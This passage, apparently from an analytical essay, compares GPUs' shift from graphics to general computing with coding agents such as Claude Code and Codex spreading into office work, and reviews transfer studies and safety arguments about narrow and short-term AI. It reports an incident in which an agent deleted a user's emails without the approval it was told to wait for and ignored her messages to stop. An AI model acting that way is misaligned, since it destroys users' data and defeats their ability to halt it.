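Rewriting programs raises the fixed cost. Thompson and Spanuth estimate that it costs $11 per line. At that rate, rewriting a program of 100,000 lines costs about $1 million, and rewriting one the size of Microsoft Office costs about $500 million. The volume needed grows in proportion to the fixed cost, so adding $500 million to the original $30 million would raise it from the 27,000 chips in the table to about 477,000. This helps explain why a hard-to-program chip such as Cell was at a disadvantage.

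Because game players had paid most of the fixed cost, scientists could buy a GPU for about as much as a good CPU, which makes T equal to 4 years in the model. The speedup needed to justify switching is then 2.4 when CPUs improve by 48 percent a year, 1.7 at 29 percent and 1.2 at 8 percent. Well-tuned programs around 2010 typically ran 2 to 5 times as fast on a GPU, so many would have been worth moving even at the peak of CPU progress, if rewriting them had cost nothing. Slower CPU progress made the switch worthwhile for more programs, but low GPU prices already accounted for much of the case for switching.

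### Is computing fragmenting?

Thompson and Spanuth conclude that computing is splitting up. When users leave CPUs for specialized chips, CPU makers have less money for improvements, so CPUs improve more slowly and more users leave. Users with enough demand and calculations that suit specialized chips end up in a "fast lane", while everybody else stays on CPUs that hardly improve.

They compare this to electric motors. In 1917 a sewing machine with a built-in motor cost $35, so one company sold a universal home motor for $11.50 that could drive several appliances. Motors did not improve fast enough for one design to suit every use, and today a hand-held fan and a blender contain very different ones. By 2018 chips were also becoming more specialized. CPUs took up less than 20 percent of the area of an iPhone's main chip, and the number of companies that could manufacture the most advanced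 chips had fallen from 25 to 4 in little more than a decade.

The GPU's history up to about 2020 fits only half of this account. Users did leave the CPU for demanding work, but many of them moved to GPUs. Graphics, simulation and AI shared one line of chips and, outside graphics, largely one programming system. Money from each group helped pay for hardware the others used, the same cycle Thompson and Spanuth describe for CPUs in their best years. In 2018 Peddie, who wrote the Computer Graphics World article, expected AI training to shift the balance between game and data-center GPUs, but not to double the data-center side. By late 2026, however, data centers brought in 93 percent of Nvidia's revenue.

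In the 2021 version of *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, Thompson and Spanuth acknowledge that GPUs benefited a broad range of applications but expect later chips to be narrower. Google's TPU, Amazon's Trainium, OpenAI's planned chip and Nvidia's separate GPU designs for games, AI and science all fit that forecast.

Their formula can also explain the delay if the GPU replaces the CPU as the chip to beat. Between 2012 and 2020, the speed of a single Nvidia GPU at running neural networks more than doubled each year. If GPUs improve by 100 percent a year, a rival chip needs a speedup of at least 2.2, however many its maker sells. If GPU progress slows to 35 percent a year, the rate Dally and colleagues expect eventually, the minimum drops to 1.4. This calculation uses speed in place of speed per dollar and assumes equal markups, so Nvidia's high margins would lower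 both minimums.

Thompson and Spanuth's prediction about who gets left behind has held up less well. They thought scientists with unusual calculations would be too small a market for special chips. Scientists did lose 64-bit speed on some AI chips, but AMD and Nvidia have since announced simulation chips that can reuse designs and software that AI customers have paid for. Neither chip has reached buyers yet, so it is too early to tell how much scientists will gain.

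## Specialized AI systems that became general, and some that did not

GPUs became more general when chip makers changed the hardware or the software that came with it. AI systems are harder to classify, because a system can be narrow in the task it learned, in the data it learned from, or only in the way a company sells it. Language models, coding agents and chess engines all started with a single official purpose, but only the chess engines were narrow in all three ways.

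### Next-word prediction

A language model learns by predicting text. At each position in a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Suppose the passage reads "The capital of France is" and the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.2. The training program computes the loss, −ln 0.2 = 1.61, and uses backpropagation to change the weights so that the loss falls. At a probability of 0.9, the loss would be 0.11. The program repeats this for billions of tokens.

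OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020 on text from the internet. According to *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay on GPT-3, GPT-2 learned common language tasks such as summarizing. GPT-3, which was 117 times larger, could pick up a new task from a few examples. A user who wanted a translation could type some French sentences with their English versions, then one more French sentence, and the model would continue the pattern. The same method worked for arithmetic, anagrams and analogies, without any change to the model's weights. Users presented their tasks as unfinished documents, much as scientists in 2003 had presented matrices to graphics processors as textures.

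The essay also suggests why predicting words might teach a model arithmetic. There are 8,100 ways to add two two-digit numbers, and a network could store all the answers in its weights. For three-digit numbers there are 810,000, and web pages contain sums of every length. A network that has learned to carry digits can predict them all with less storage, so with enough data and a large enough network, training should favor learning the rule over memorizing the answers. This is a conjecture, though it fits the fact that the much smaller GPT-2 showed little of GPT-3's ability to learn from examples.

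These models were probably never specialists. Their only task was to predict the next word, but their training text covered nearly every subject, and predicting the next word of a chemistry page takes some knowledge of chemistry. Andrew Ng, in *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, credits the breadth of the public web for their range and contrasts them with earlier programs that learned only to predict house prices or play one game. GPT-3 is therefore a weak example of a specialist becoming general, and a better example of people finding out late how much a system could do. At first, it could handle a wide range of tasks but did not beat specialized programs on all of them.

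### Claude Code and Cowork

Coding agents are a better example of systems that started as specialists. Anthropic released Claude Code as a command-line tool in February 2025, according to Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026), and OpenAI followed with Codex in April. Both products combine a language model with a harness, the software that lets the model act on a computer. The harness sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools. The model replies with a command, such as one that lists the files in a folder. The harness runs the command and sends back the result, and the model then replies with another command or reports that the job is done.

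This loop can also be used for work other than programming. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about these tools on his blog, quotes Barry Zhang of Anthropic, who called Claude Code a general-purpose agent in October 2025 and explained that "bash + filesystem were all we needed". (Bash is a program that runs typed commands.) An agent that can run commands and edit files can fix a bug, and it can also add up a year of bank payments.

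Users soon tried Claude Code on tasks other than coding. In Transformer's *Claude Code is about so much more than coding*, a journalist with no coding experience describes using it for two weeks. Claude Code drafted a tax filing from bank statements and invoices, reformatted spreadsheets, planned a vacation and, with a browser extension, booked theater tickets for a night when the journalist was free. The journalist expected the terminal, where users had to type commands, to keep most people away for a while.

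Anthropic dealt with that obstacle in January 2026 by releasing Cowork, a version inside its desktop app that it described as "Claude Code for the rest of your work". At first only subscribers on plans costing $100 or $200 a month could use it, but Anthropic soon extended it to the $20 plan. By July, OpenAI's desktop app also had a mode for office work, which Willison considered "a less intimidating skin on top of Codex".

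The product was specialized, but people could already ask its underlying model about taxes and travel in an ordinary chat window. Cowork gave office workers a convenient way to use an existing system, somewhat as CUDA had given scientists a way to use a chip sold for games. Some models were specialized too, such as GPT-5.2-Codex, which OpenAI made for Codex. OpenAI argued that better coding makes an agent more capable at all kinds of office work, since "everything is controlled by code".

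Agents that could do many kinds of tasks were not necessarily reliable. Software suits agents partly because a programmer can test the result and restore an old version, and an inbox has fewer such safeguards. In February 2026 Summer Yue told OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to suggest which emails to delete and to wait for her approval. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the software condensed its record of the conversation and lost her instruction. It began deleting emails and kept going while she typed messages telling it to stop.

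### The 137-fold growth in Codex users

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on how far a coding agent has spread beyond programmers. Its *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that the number of individual non-developers using Codex grew 137-fold between August 2025 and early June 2026, while the number at outside organizations grew 189-fold and the number within OpenAI grew 12-fold. The data come from *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, all of whom worked for OpenAI as employees or contractors. The Next Web objects in *OpenAI says nearly all its employees have switched from chatbots to Codex* that the company selling the product is also measuring its success.

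A "non-developer" in these figures is someone whose requests are mostly not about software. A program labels each request as software development, other work or personal use, and each user gets their most common label from the 30 days before June 11, 2026. An accountant who mostly asks for scripts therefore counts as a developer. Johnston and colleagues checked the labels against the job titles of a small sample of employees, and the labels matched for more than 90 percent of both engineers and sales staff. Those jobs are easy to classify, so the check is weaker evidence that the labels are accurate for people with mixed jobs.

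The growth figure has several other weaknesses:

- The chart sets August 1, 2025 to 1 and shows only multiples of it. Codex had been out for less than four months then, initially in a limited release. Growth from 100 users to 13,700 and growth from 10,000 to 1.37 million would look the same.
- Someone who used Codex in August and gave it up before May 2026 has no recent requests to label. If the chart leaves such people out, the starting number is too low and the growth too high. People who switched from coding to other work have the opposite effect, because they count as non-developers from the beginning.
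- OpenAI launched a desktop app and opened Codex to free accounts in February 2026, so part of the growth reflects easier and cheaper access.
- The chart uses a 3 percent sample and counts anyone active in the previous 28 days, although OpenAI's summary calls them weekly users.

Even after this growth, fewer than 1 percent of the individuals who used ChatGPT or Codex in a 28-day period used Codex. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* makes the same point and adds that those few users use it heavily. Codex produced 16.5 percent of individual users' output tokens, so the average Codex user got at least about 20 times as much text from Codex as the average ChatGPT user got from ChatGPT. Software work was still the largest category in every group.

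There is convincing evidence that people use Codex for other work, but the figure of 137 is a poor guide to how many do. The difference between OpenAI and its customers is more informative. The average lawyer or recruiter at OpenAI gets more than 85 percent of their output tokens from Codex, while the average user on an outside organization's legal team gets 1.9 percent. OpenAI's employees have unlimited use, training and colleagues who know the product, as well as an obvious reason to favor it. Johnston and colleagues conclude that adoption depends heavily on such conditions and not only on what the model can do.

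### Chess engines and AlphaFold

A chess engine such as Stockfish takes a board position and returns a move. It searches millions of possible continuations and scores the positions they lead to. Users can't usefully encode other problems as chess positions, so they have no opportunity to discover other abilities. The engine is unlikely to have any, because playing better chess never required it to learn about anything else. Its users also want stronger chess, so its developers have little reason to make it more flexible.

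The methods behind game programs have proved much more general than the programs themselves. In 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used one learning method, AlphaZero, for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, but trained a separate network for each. AlphaZero's successor, MuZero, learned without being told the rules and also mastered Atari video games, again with separate training for each game. In 2020 the chess program Stockfish adopted a kind of small neural network first developed for shogi.

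DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, has expanded more than any chess engine. DeepMind released a version for groups of proteins in 2021, and in 2023 adapted the system to estimate which mutations cause disease. AlphaFold 3, from 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. Biologists wanted these extensions because proteins function mostly by binding to other molecules. But researchers had to design and train each new version, and all of them stayed within molecular biology. Demand for flexibility seems to have widened AlphaFold only within its users' field, and its input and output formats prevented anyone else from using it for unrelated work.

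### Does training on mathematics help in other fields?

If skills learned in one field carry over to others, a company could train a model on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and also improve its legal work or planning without training it separately on those tasks. Researchers test this by training a model further on one kind of problem and measuring its scores on others. They use two main methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce worked solutions, often written by a stronger model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each problem, a program checks them, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like those that scored well.

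In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) examined more than 20 published models and found that, for most of those good at mathematics, the gains had not transferred to other fields. They then trained Qwen3-14B, an open model, on mathematics alone. With reinforcement learning, it improved on nearly every test, including ones unrelated to mathematics. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used the same base model and problems from the same collection, and also trained Google's Gemma-3-12B. The table gives scores in percent before and after reinforcement learning.

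| Test | Qwen, Huan and colleagues | Qwen, Cheng and colleagues | Gemma, Cheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 60.4 → 87.8 | 75.5 → 87.4 | 80.9 → 82.9 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 → 40.6 | 29.4 → 35.3 | 30.5 → 30.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.6 → 57.7 | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 → 65.4 | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 → 70.0 | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |
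| Spotting false claims (HaluEval) | 35.7 → 40.7 | 35.8 → 29.1 | 61.2 → 60.2 |
| Using software tools (ToolUse) | not tested | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |

Most of the 55-point gain in planning that Huan and colleagues measured may come from the way they ran the test. They measured 10.7 for the untrained model, while the other group measured 54.3, and the two groups' scores after training were almost the same. The untrained model may, for example, have failed to put its answers in the expected form. In the repeat experiment, two small gains, in following instructions and spotting false claims, also became losses. Gains in programming and science held up for Qwen, but Gemma barely changed in programming and got worse at science.

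Supervised fine-tuning did more damage. Training Qwen to copy solutions from a stronger model cut its instruction score from 69.2 to 42.3 in the first experiment and from 66.2 to 22.0 in the second. *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* (2025) also found declines on nearly all general reasoning tests after fine-tuning on mathematics.

Law, medicine and finance are harder targets. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested them directly by comparing 18 published models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 percentage points in the fields a model had trained on and fell by 3.19 points elsewhere. A few large changes affect these averages, but 12 of the 18 models got worse outside their own fields, and 8 got worse within them. Training on mathematics helped with programming, and vice versa.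 Models trained on either or both gained 11.08 points in mathematics and 5.82 in programming, but lost 0.27 points on questions about law, medicine, finance and general facts.

In a controlled experiment, Hu and colleagues also trained three copies of one small model on 40,000 problems each, one copy on mathematics, one on programming and one on knowledge-heavy subjects. No copy's overall performance outside its own field improved significantly, though the one trained on knowledge-heavy subjects got better at mathematics and worse at its own field. A different model trained on mathematics gained 1.41 points in other fields, so the lack of significant improvement does not hold for every starting model.

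Training on other fields seems to improve a model's mathematics more readily than training on mathematics improves its performance in other fields. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) describes a model that trained only on logic-style puzzles. The share of very hard mathematics problems it could solve at least once in 32 attempts rose from 16 to 36 percent. *When Domains Interact* (2026) trained a smaller Qwen model on each of four fields and found that all four raised its mathematics score, with puzzles helping least. Skill at logic and puzzles improved mainly with training on logic and puzzles. A company that measures only mathematics could therefore wrongly conclude that training on any field improves all the others.

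### Why the results differ

Cheng and colleagues explain the mixture of gains and losses with a simple model. A language model first picks a method for solving a problem and then carries it out. Reinforcement learning increases the probability of methods that work on the training problems and reduces that of the others. For a new problem similar enough to the training problems, the probability of picking a working method becomes

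P(after) = P(favored and works) / P(favored)

where both probabilities on the right are those before training.

Suppose a model uses method A half the time, B 30 percent and C 20 percent, and training favors A and C equally until the model stops using B. If only A works on the new problem, success rises from 50 percent to 0.5/0.7, or 71 percent. If only B works, success falls from 30 percent to zero. This assumes the model carries out whichever method it picks perfectly, so real changes should be less extreme.

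The experiments give the idea some support. Cheng and colleagues collected 16 answers to each of 240 questions from Qwen before and after training. The average number of different methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On a competition with 30 problems, Qwen's success rate on a single attempt rose from 16 to 33 percent, but the number of problems it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts fell from 27 to 25. A drop of two problems is weak evidence of lost ability. On BoxNet, a planning task, the equivalent measure rose from 34 to 51 percent. About 13 percent of the trained model's answers used a method absent from the original model's 16 answers. Those methods may be new, or they may have been too rare to appear in 16 tries.

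### Code as training material

Code usually makes up 10 to 30 percent of a language model's pretraining text. According to *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), code is usually expected to help outside programming because it is logically consistent, less ambiguous than ordinary language and built from smaller parts. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) compared existing models and found that reasoning in ordinary language was best when code made up about 15 to 25 percent of the pretraining data.

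Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, tested whether training on code improves mathematical reasoning. They trained models from scratch on about 10 trillion tokens, with and without standalone programs. Both versions of the training data included pages that mix code with explanations. Including the standalone programs improved programming, as expected, but lowered mathematics results by 14.38 percent. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the gains earlier studies attributed to code came from the explanations around it.

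The total amount of text was the same in both versions, so removing code made room for more of everything else. If code were 20 percent of the data and mathematics 10 percent, removing the code would raise mathematics to 12.5 percent. The experiment therefore shows only that standalone code taught less mathematics than the text that replaced it, not that code harms reasoning.

Most of OpenAI's argument for building a general agent on a coding agent still holds despite these results. An agent benefits from writing good code because it uses code to open a spreadsheet or rename a thousand files. This is true even if learning to code hasn't made the model any better at interpreting a contract.

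### Ng's argument

Andrew Ng argues that language models are general, but less so than they appear, because developers add many of their skills one at a time. Once laboratories had used most of the open web, they needed more targeted work to make progress. To improve a model in one area of finance or one programming language, researchers may have to find or generate a lot of data, remove duplicates and poor text, and rewrite the rest. To teach it to use a browser, developers may build many simulated environments for it to practice in. People generalize more widely after reading far less text.

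The transfer experiments mostly support him. Models needed training data on logic and puzzles to improve at them, and training on mathematics did little for law or medicine. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Cheng's 48,000 mathematics problems raised Qwen's score on a programming contest from 23.6 to 30.2 percent. But it also raised the model's score on a mathematics competition from 33.1 to 46.2 percent, so training data for one subject can also help with another. These experiments used models with at most 32 billion weights, far smaller than GPT-3, and the results may not apply to larger models. Nearly all the training was also brief and covered only one or two subjects, and *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) warns that conclusions drawn from mathematics and programming may not apply to other fields.

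As one example, Ng wrote that language models could not reliably use simple websites, but the journalist at Transformer has since had Claude Code book theater tickets on one. A single success doesn't establish reliability, and developers may well have achieved it through the laborious practice that Ng describes. How the model acquired the skill makes no difference to someone who just needs tickets, but it matters to someone whose task no laboratory has prepared for, such as a clerk using an obscure company database. The model then has to rely on whatever carries over from other work. Ng expects piecemeal additions, together with the limited generalization that models do show, to keep progress rapid.

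## What the GPU precedent supports about AI, and the objections

GPUs and coding agents both spread beyond the work their makers sold them for. An argument from the first case to AI in general has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A specialized tool can become general before its makers plan it, if customers in its own field demand flexibility and its core operation is useful in many other fields.
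2. Some specialized AI systems meet both conditions.
3. Therefore, the narrowness of those systems may not last.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but the words "can" and "may" make it modest. Even if both premises are true, they don't establish how likely the change is or how long it would take.

### Testing the premises

Premise 1 needs only one example, and the GPU is one, though its move into science was partly planned. By 2003, three years before Nvidia announced CUDA, researchers were solving equations on graphics cards using features that game developers had asked for. But the cards became convenient for science only after their makers helped, and Nvidia added scatter and barriers on purpose. The premise therefore holds for the range of problems GPUs could solve, but much less for how efficiently they solved them. "Demand" also has to mean that customers pay for more flexible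 versions, since Cell and Larrabee were suited to the arithmetic but didn't bring in that income.

Coding agents are the best evidence for premise 2. Programmers need an agent that can handle any project, and the same tools work outside programming. AlphaFold meets the first condition only within molecular biology, and a chess engine meets neither.

Coding agents, however, were never very narrow, because they run on general language models. Karpathy (2022), an AI researcher, called earlier neural networks special-purpose computers and GPT a general-purpose one that users reconfigure with prompts. *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* similarly argues that pretrained models turned AI from an application into a general-purpose technology. A product built on such a model is narrow mainly in its instructions, tools, price and intended customers, which are much easier to change than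 a chip's circuits. Nvidia spent four years designing the G80, while Anthropic released Cowork less than a year after Claude Code.

Premise 2 has little support for systems built on a narrow model, such as a network trained only to read X-rays. The argument is strongest for products that anyone who knows how they work should already expect to be general.

### Universality and the ladder of generality

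Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, describe a threshold from computer science that explains why range can grow so suddenly. Machines below the threshold are restricted. For example, a machine with a fixed number of memory states can't check whether an arbitrarily long row of opening brackets is followed by an equal number of closing ones, because it eventually runs out of states to keep count. A machine with suitable rules and unlimited memory that it can read and write can be universal. All universal machines can compute the same things, so above the threshold a system is limited by its total resources rather than by the complexity of its parts.

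*Scaffolded LLMs as natural language computers* applies this idea to AI. A language model that can read from and write to a large external memory has the same basic design as a general-purpose computer, but operates on text instead of bits. It is fully general in theory, but in practice it may be far too slow or make too many mistakes. Speed is the less permanent obstacle. A task that takes a thousand times too long becomes practical after ten doublings of speed, which would take less than ten years at the rate GPUs sped up neural networks from 2012 to 2020. A safety argument that depends on a universal system being too slow for some task therefore needs an estimate of how long that will remain true.

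Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, describe the history of computing as a "ladder of generality". Each step removes some of the work that a new task requires:

| Step | What a new task still requires |
|---|---|
| Special-purpose hardware | a new machine |
| Programmable computers | setting up the machine again |
| Stored-program computers | new software |
| Machine learning | a dataset and a learning algorithm that suits it |
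| Deep learning | a dataset, with less work on choosing features by hand |
| Pretrained models | some examples, or a smaller dataset |
| Instruction-tuned models | a request in ordinary language |

Understanding AI's *Six principles for thinking about AI risk* quotes a 2024 book that describes generality in AI as a ladder rather than a division between "general" and "not general". The book doesn't claim to know what the next step is or how many remain. The ladder is also a more useful way to describe the GPU, which moved from the bottom to the programmable steps between 1999 and 2007 and then helped make deep learning practical.

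Parts of one system can differ in how specialized they are. Google's TPU is close to special-purpose hardware, yet it runs language models that accept requests about almost anything. Chips can therefore become more specialized while the AI systems that run on them become more general, so a return to specialized hardware is poor evidence that AI systems will stay narrow.

### Can safety rest on a system being narrow?

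One reading of the GPU precedent is that developers and regulators should not assume a system will stay narrow because its makers intended it to. EVGA's statement that graphics hardware was not meant to replace a CPU accurately described the makers' intentions but was a poor guide to how people would use later cards. Similarly, a safety test that covers only a coding agent's programming would miss what the agent might do to an email inbox. Narrowness is still a good safety argument when a system's inputs and outputs enforce it, as with a chess engine that can only return legal moves and so cannot delete email.

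In 2022, Barak and Edelman proposed a different restriction, which would limit how long-term an AI system's goals can be. They were concerned that people could lose control of powerful AI systems that pursue long-term goals against humanity's interests. They argued that most of AI's usefulness would come from systems with short-term goals, and that people assisted by such systems could compete successfully with an AI that has long-term ones. By their definition, a system has a goal if pursuing that goal is the simplest explanation of its past actions. Winning a chess game or designing a bridge is a short-term goal, while planning a company's strategy for a decade is a long-term one.

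The range of a system's tasks can vary independently of the length of its goals, as four invented examples illustrate. 

| | Short-term goal | Long-term goal |
|---|---|---|
| Few kinds of task | a chess engine that tries to win one game | a program that manages one forest for 50 years |
| Many kinds of task | an assistant that handles one request at a time | a system that runs a company for a decade |

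Barak and Edelman's "short-term AI" can drive cars, trade shares and write software. The argument from GPUs is about the range of tasks a system can do, so Barak and Edelman could accept all three of its steps and still hold that short-term goals keep such systems safe.

One of their reasons is that long-range forecasts stay inaccurate however clever the forecaster is. They cite Swedish army tests as evidence that leadership depends less on cognitive skill. Heads of companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, and doctors about 1.2. This is weak evidence about AI, because boards choose leaders for many other qualities and the scores cover only the human range.

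Another reason is that longer tasks are harder to train on. If a system gets a reward only after H steps, and each step has a probability p of leading to a dead end, its chance of reaching the reward is (1 − p)^H. With p at 1 percent, that chance is 37 percent for 100 steps but only about 0.004 percent for 1,000. Barak and Edelman attribute part of AlphaZero's success to its ability to return to an earlier chess position and try again. But programmers can also restore an earlier version of their software, and a system can be rewarded for passing tests along the way. Training on long tasks is therefore easier in programming than in most of the real world.

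They also argue that training on short objectives does not normally produce long-term goals. Suppose a language model's loss on ordinary text is 3 per token, or 300 for 100 tokens. If it repeated "blah" instead, the loss might be 10 per token for the first ten tokens and almost nothing after that, or about 100 in total. A model that minimized its total loss over its own output would write "blah" forever. GPT-3 does not, because its training scored each prediction separately, on text that people had written.

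Short operations can add up to long jobs, both on GPUs and in AI systems. When an early CUDA card drove a screen, each kernel was limited to five seconds, but a simulation could run for days because the CPU kept starting new kernels. Similarly, a coding agent's harness keeps prompting a language model for new replies. If the harness also stores a plan and returns to it for months, a long-term goal may be the simplest explanation of the whole system's actions, even though each reply serves a short-term one.

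Barak and Edelman expected people to use models over longer periods than their training covered, but their claim that short-term systems "cannot by design have any long-term goals" is too strong. They concede in a footnote that training in short episodes might accidentally produce a system with long-term goals, though they think preventing this would be easier than aligning a system meant to have such goals. Their proposal would be more convincing if it also limited how long a harness may continue a job, what it may remember between jobs, and what it may do without approval. Customers who want longer jobs would press for looser limits, much as game developers pressed for longer shaders.

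Their advice to use short-term AI to secure software and monitor other AI systems doesn't depend on settling any of this, and following it would also help against human attackers.

### Does specialization return?

The other reading of the precedent is that a device is general only relative to some set of jobs, and that specialization returns once one job becomes important enough. *The General Purpose Pendulum* (Loukides, 2022) traces a 70-year movement from code-breaking machines to computers that replaced typewriters, stereos and televisions. Loukides thought custom chips from Google and Amazon might be the start of a swing back toward specialization. The new specialized devices need not resemble the old ones, however. A Sonos speaker, for example, does less than a laptop but is very different from a 1980s stereo.

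AI100's *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021), a report from a long-running Stanford study, describes a similar back-and-forth in AI research. Researchers pursued general methods in the 1960s and 1970s, shifted toward expert systems with hand-coded knowledge in the 1980s, and returned to general methods with deep learning in the 2010s.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, go further in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) and reject generality as a goal. They argue that humans are specialists too, and seem general only because they can't see their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but ordinary computers beat him easily. In place of artificial general intelligence (AGI), they propose a system that can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can learn useful tasks that humans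 can't. They would measure it by how quickly it learns.

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues also argue for more specific goals, partly because talk of AGI creates an illusion of consensus.

Goldfeder and colleagues base much of their case on the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning method is best for every problem. For example, there are eight possible sequences of three bits, and any rule for guessing the third bit from the first two will be right for exactly four of them. A rule can do better only if some sequences are more common than others. They add that training on several tasks can make a model worse at each, and that AlphaFold succeeded by concentrating on proteins. They conclude that different AI systems should handle tasks as unlike as folding proteins and folding laundry.

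The theorem gives equal weight to every possible problem, including countless ones that nobody wants solved. Useful problems have a lot in common. Graphics, molecular dynamics and neural networks all needed parallel arithmetic, so one chip could serve them well. A single AI system could likewise be good at most paid work, even though the theorem rules out one that is best at everything.

Their point about limited resources is stronger, though they treat the budget as fixed. A general product can attract more money than a specialized one. If fifty fields each contribute $10 million to a chip and half the total goes into parts they all use, each field benefits from $250 million of shared development instead of the $10 million it could have spent alone. Ageia's card lost to GPUs even though it was probably better at some physics calculations.

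They also cite models that send each query to specialized internal parts as evidence for specialization. That reasonably explains the models' efficiency, but the user still has one system that does many things, just as a GPU with tensor cores and texture circuits is still one programmable chip. A general agent can also call a separate specialized system such as AlphaFold, as a CPU launches a kernel on a GPU.

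Demis Hassabis, who heads DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected to an earlier version of the claim about humans. They said it confused general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that brains can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that with limited time, memory and attention, people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. The two sides are largely describing different things, since the objection is about what brains could learn in principle and the reply is about how people perform with real resources.

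Replacing generality with adaptability changes little for safety. A system that can quickly learn any important task stays narrow only until someone teaches it another. If Goldfeder and colleagues get the AI they want, a list of its current abilities will be an even less reliable guide to what it can do a month later.

The evidence for delay is better in work that requires new data from the physical world. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that self-driving cars improved much more slowly than experts had expected, because developers had to discover rare situations on real streets. Waymo took more than a decade to launch its first driverless taxi service. A coding agent can move into spreadsheet work without collecting such data, but moving into surgery would require it.

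### Objections to the precedent

The GPU is a single case that people selected because they already knew how it turned out. Most specialized chips stayed specialized, and several of Loukides's examples did not follow the GPU's path. Dedicated word processors, which were small computers built for typing, did not grow into general machines, and personal computers replaced them. We therefore can't infer from the GPU how often specialized systems become general. The comparison with Cell, Larrabee and the others gives some reason to think that paying customers and shared arithmetic matter, but we can't derive a probability from it. For a safety assessment, the route may matter less than the result, because the user ends up with a system that does both coding and office work whether a coding agent takes on office work or a general assistant takes over coding.

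A second objection is that nothing about the GPU was accidental, since engineers chose to add every feature. They did choose each feature, but not the overall result. They added floating-point shaders for better highlights and branches for more complicated effects, and nobody at ATI or Nvidia had to decide in 2002 that the cards should solve equations. The objection is still useful, because each decision gave the maker a chance to ask what else the feature allowed. AI developers have the same chance when they give an agent access to files, email or a browser. They have less control over what a model learns in training. OpenAI did not add GPT-3's ability to learn from examples as a feature, so there was no decision to add it that developers could have reviewed.

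The third objection, that a chip has no goals, is correct and limits the argument more than the other two. GPUs did new kinds of work only when people gave it to them, so the precedent offers no evidence that an AI system will develop aims of its own or resist control. It is relevant to misuse, and to accidents in which a system does a job that nobody tested it for, because neither requires the system to have goals.

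### Signs that a specialized AI system is becoming general

Several changes that accompanied the spread of GPUs beyond graphics have counterparts that outsiders or developers could look for in an AI system.

| Sign | In GPUs | In an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Users disguise other work as the official task | matrices stored as textures | office work presented as a programming project |
| Makers remove limits that mainly bother outsiders | scatter and barriers in the G80 | a version of a coding tool without the command line |
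| New tasks take less preparation | CUDA replaced rectangles and textures | fewer examples or hours of training per task |
| Training or design for one field helps in others | floating-point shaders helped simulations | higher scores on unrelated tests |
| Specialists lose customers to a less specialized rival | game physics moved from Ageia's card to GPUs | buyers drop dedicated software for a general agent |

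The first sign, people using a system for something other than its official task, probably appears earliest because users can start before the maker does anything. Developers can measure it as the share of requests outside that task, but they should also publish absolute numbers, which OpenAI left out of its growth chart for Codex.

Goldfeder and colleagues propose speed of learning as a measure of intelligence, and it would also work as a warning sign. A tester could choose tasks that the developer is unlikely to have trained for, such as using an obscure company database, and record how many examples each new version of the system needs to reach a fixed standard. If the system first needs 10,000 examples, then 500, and then only a page of instructions, its range is growing, even if the developer still sells it for one purpose. The tester would need new tasks each time, because developers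 may train on the old ones.

Job length needs its own measurement because a system can take on longer jobs without taking on new kinds of jobs. A tester can record how long an agent works without human approval and how much it carries over from one job to the next.

Makers may also narrow their products, by splitting one into several, as Nvidia has done with its chips for games, AI and science, or by cutting back abilities that few customers pay for, as it did with 64-bit arithmetic speed in Blackwell Ultra. When an AI product no longer offers an ability, a tester should check whether the maker has removed it from the model or only hidden it from the menu.
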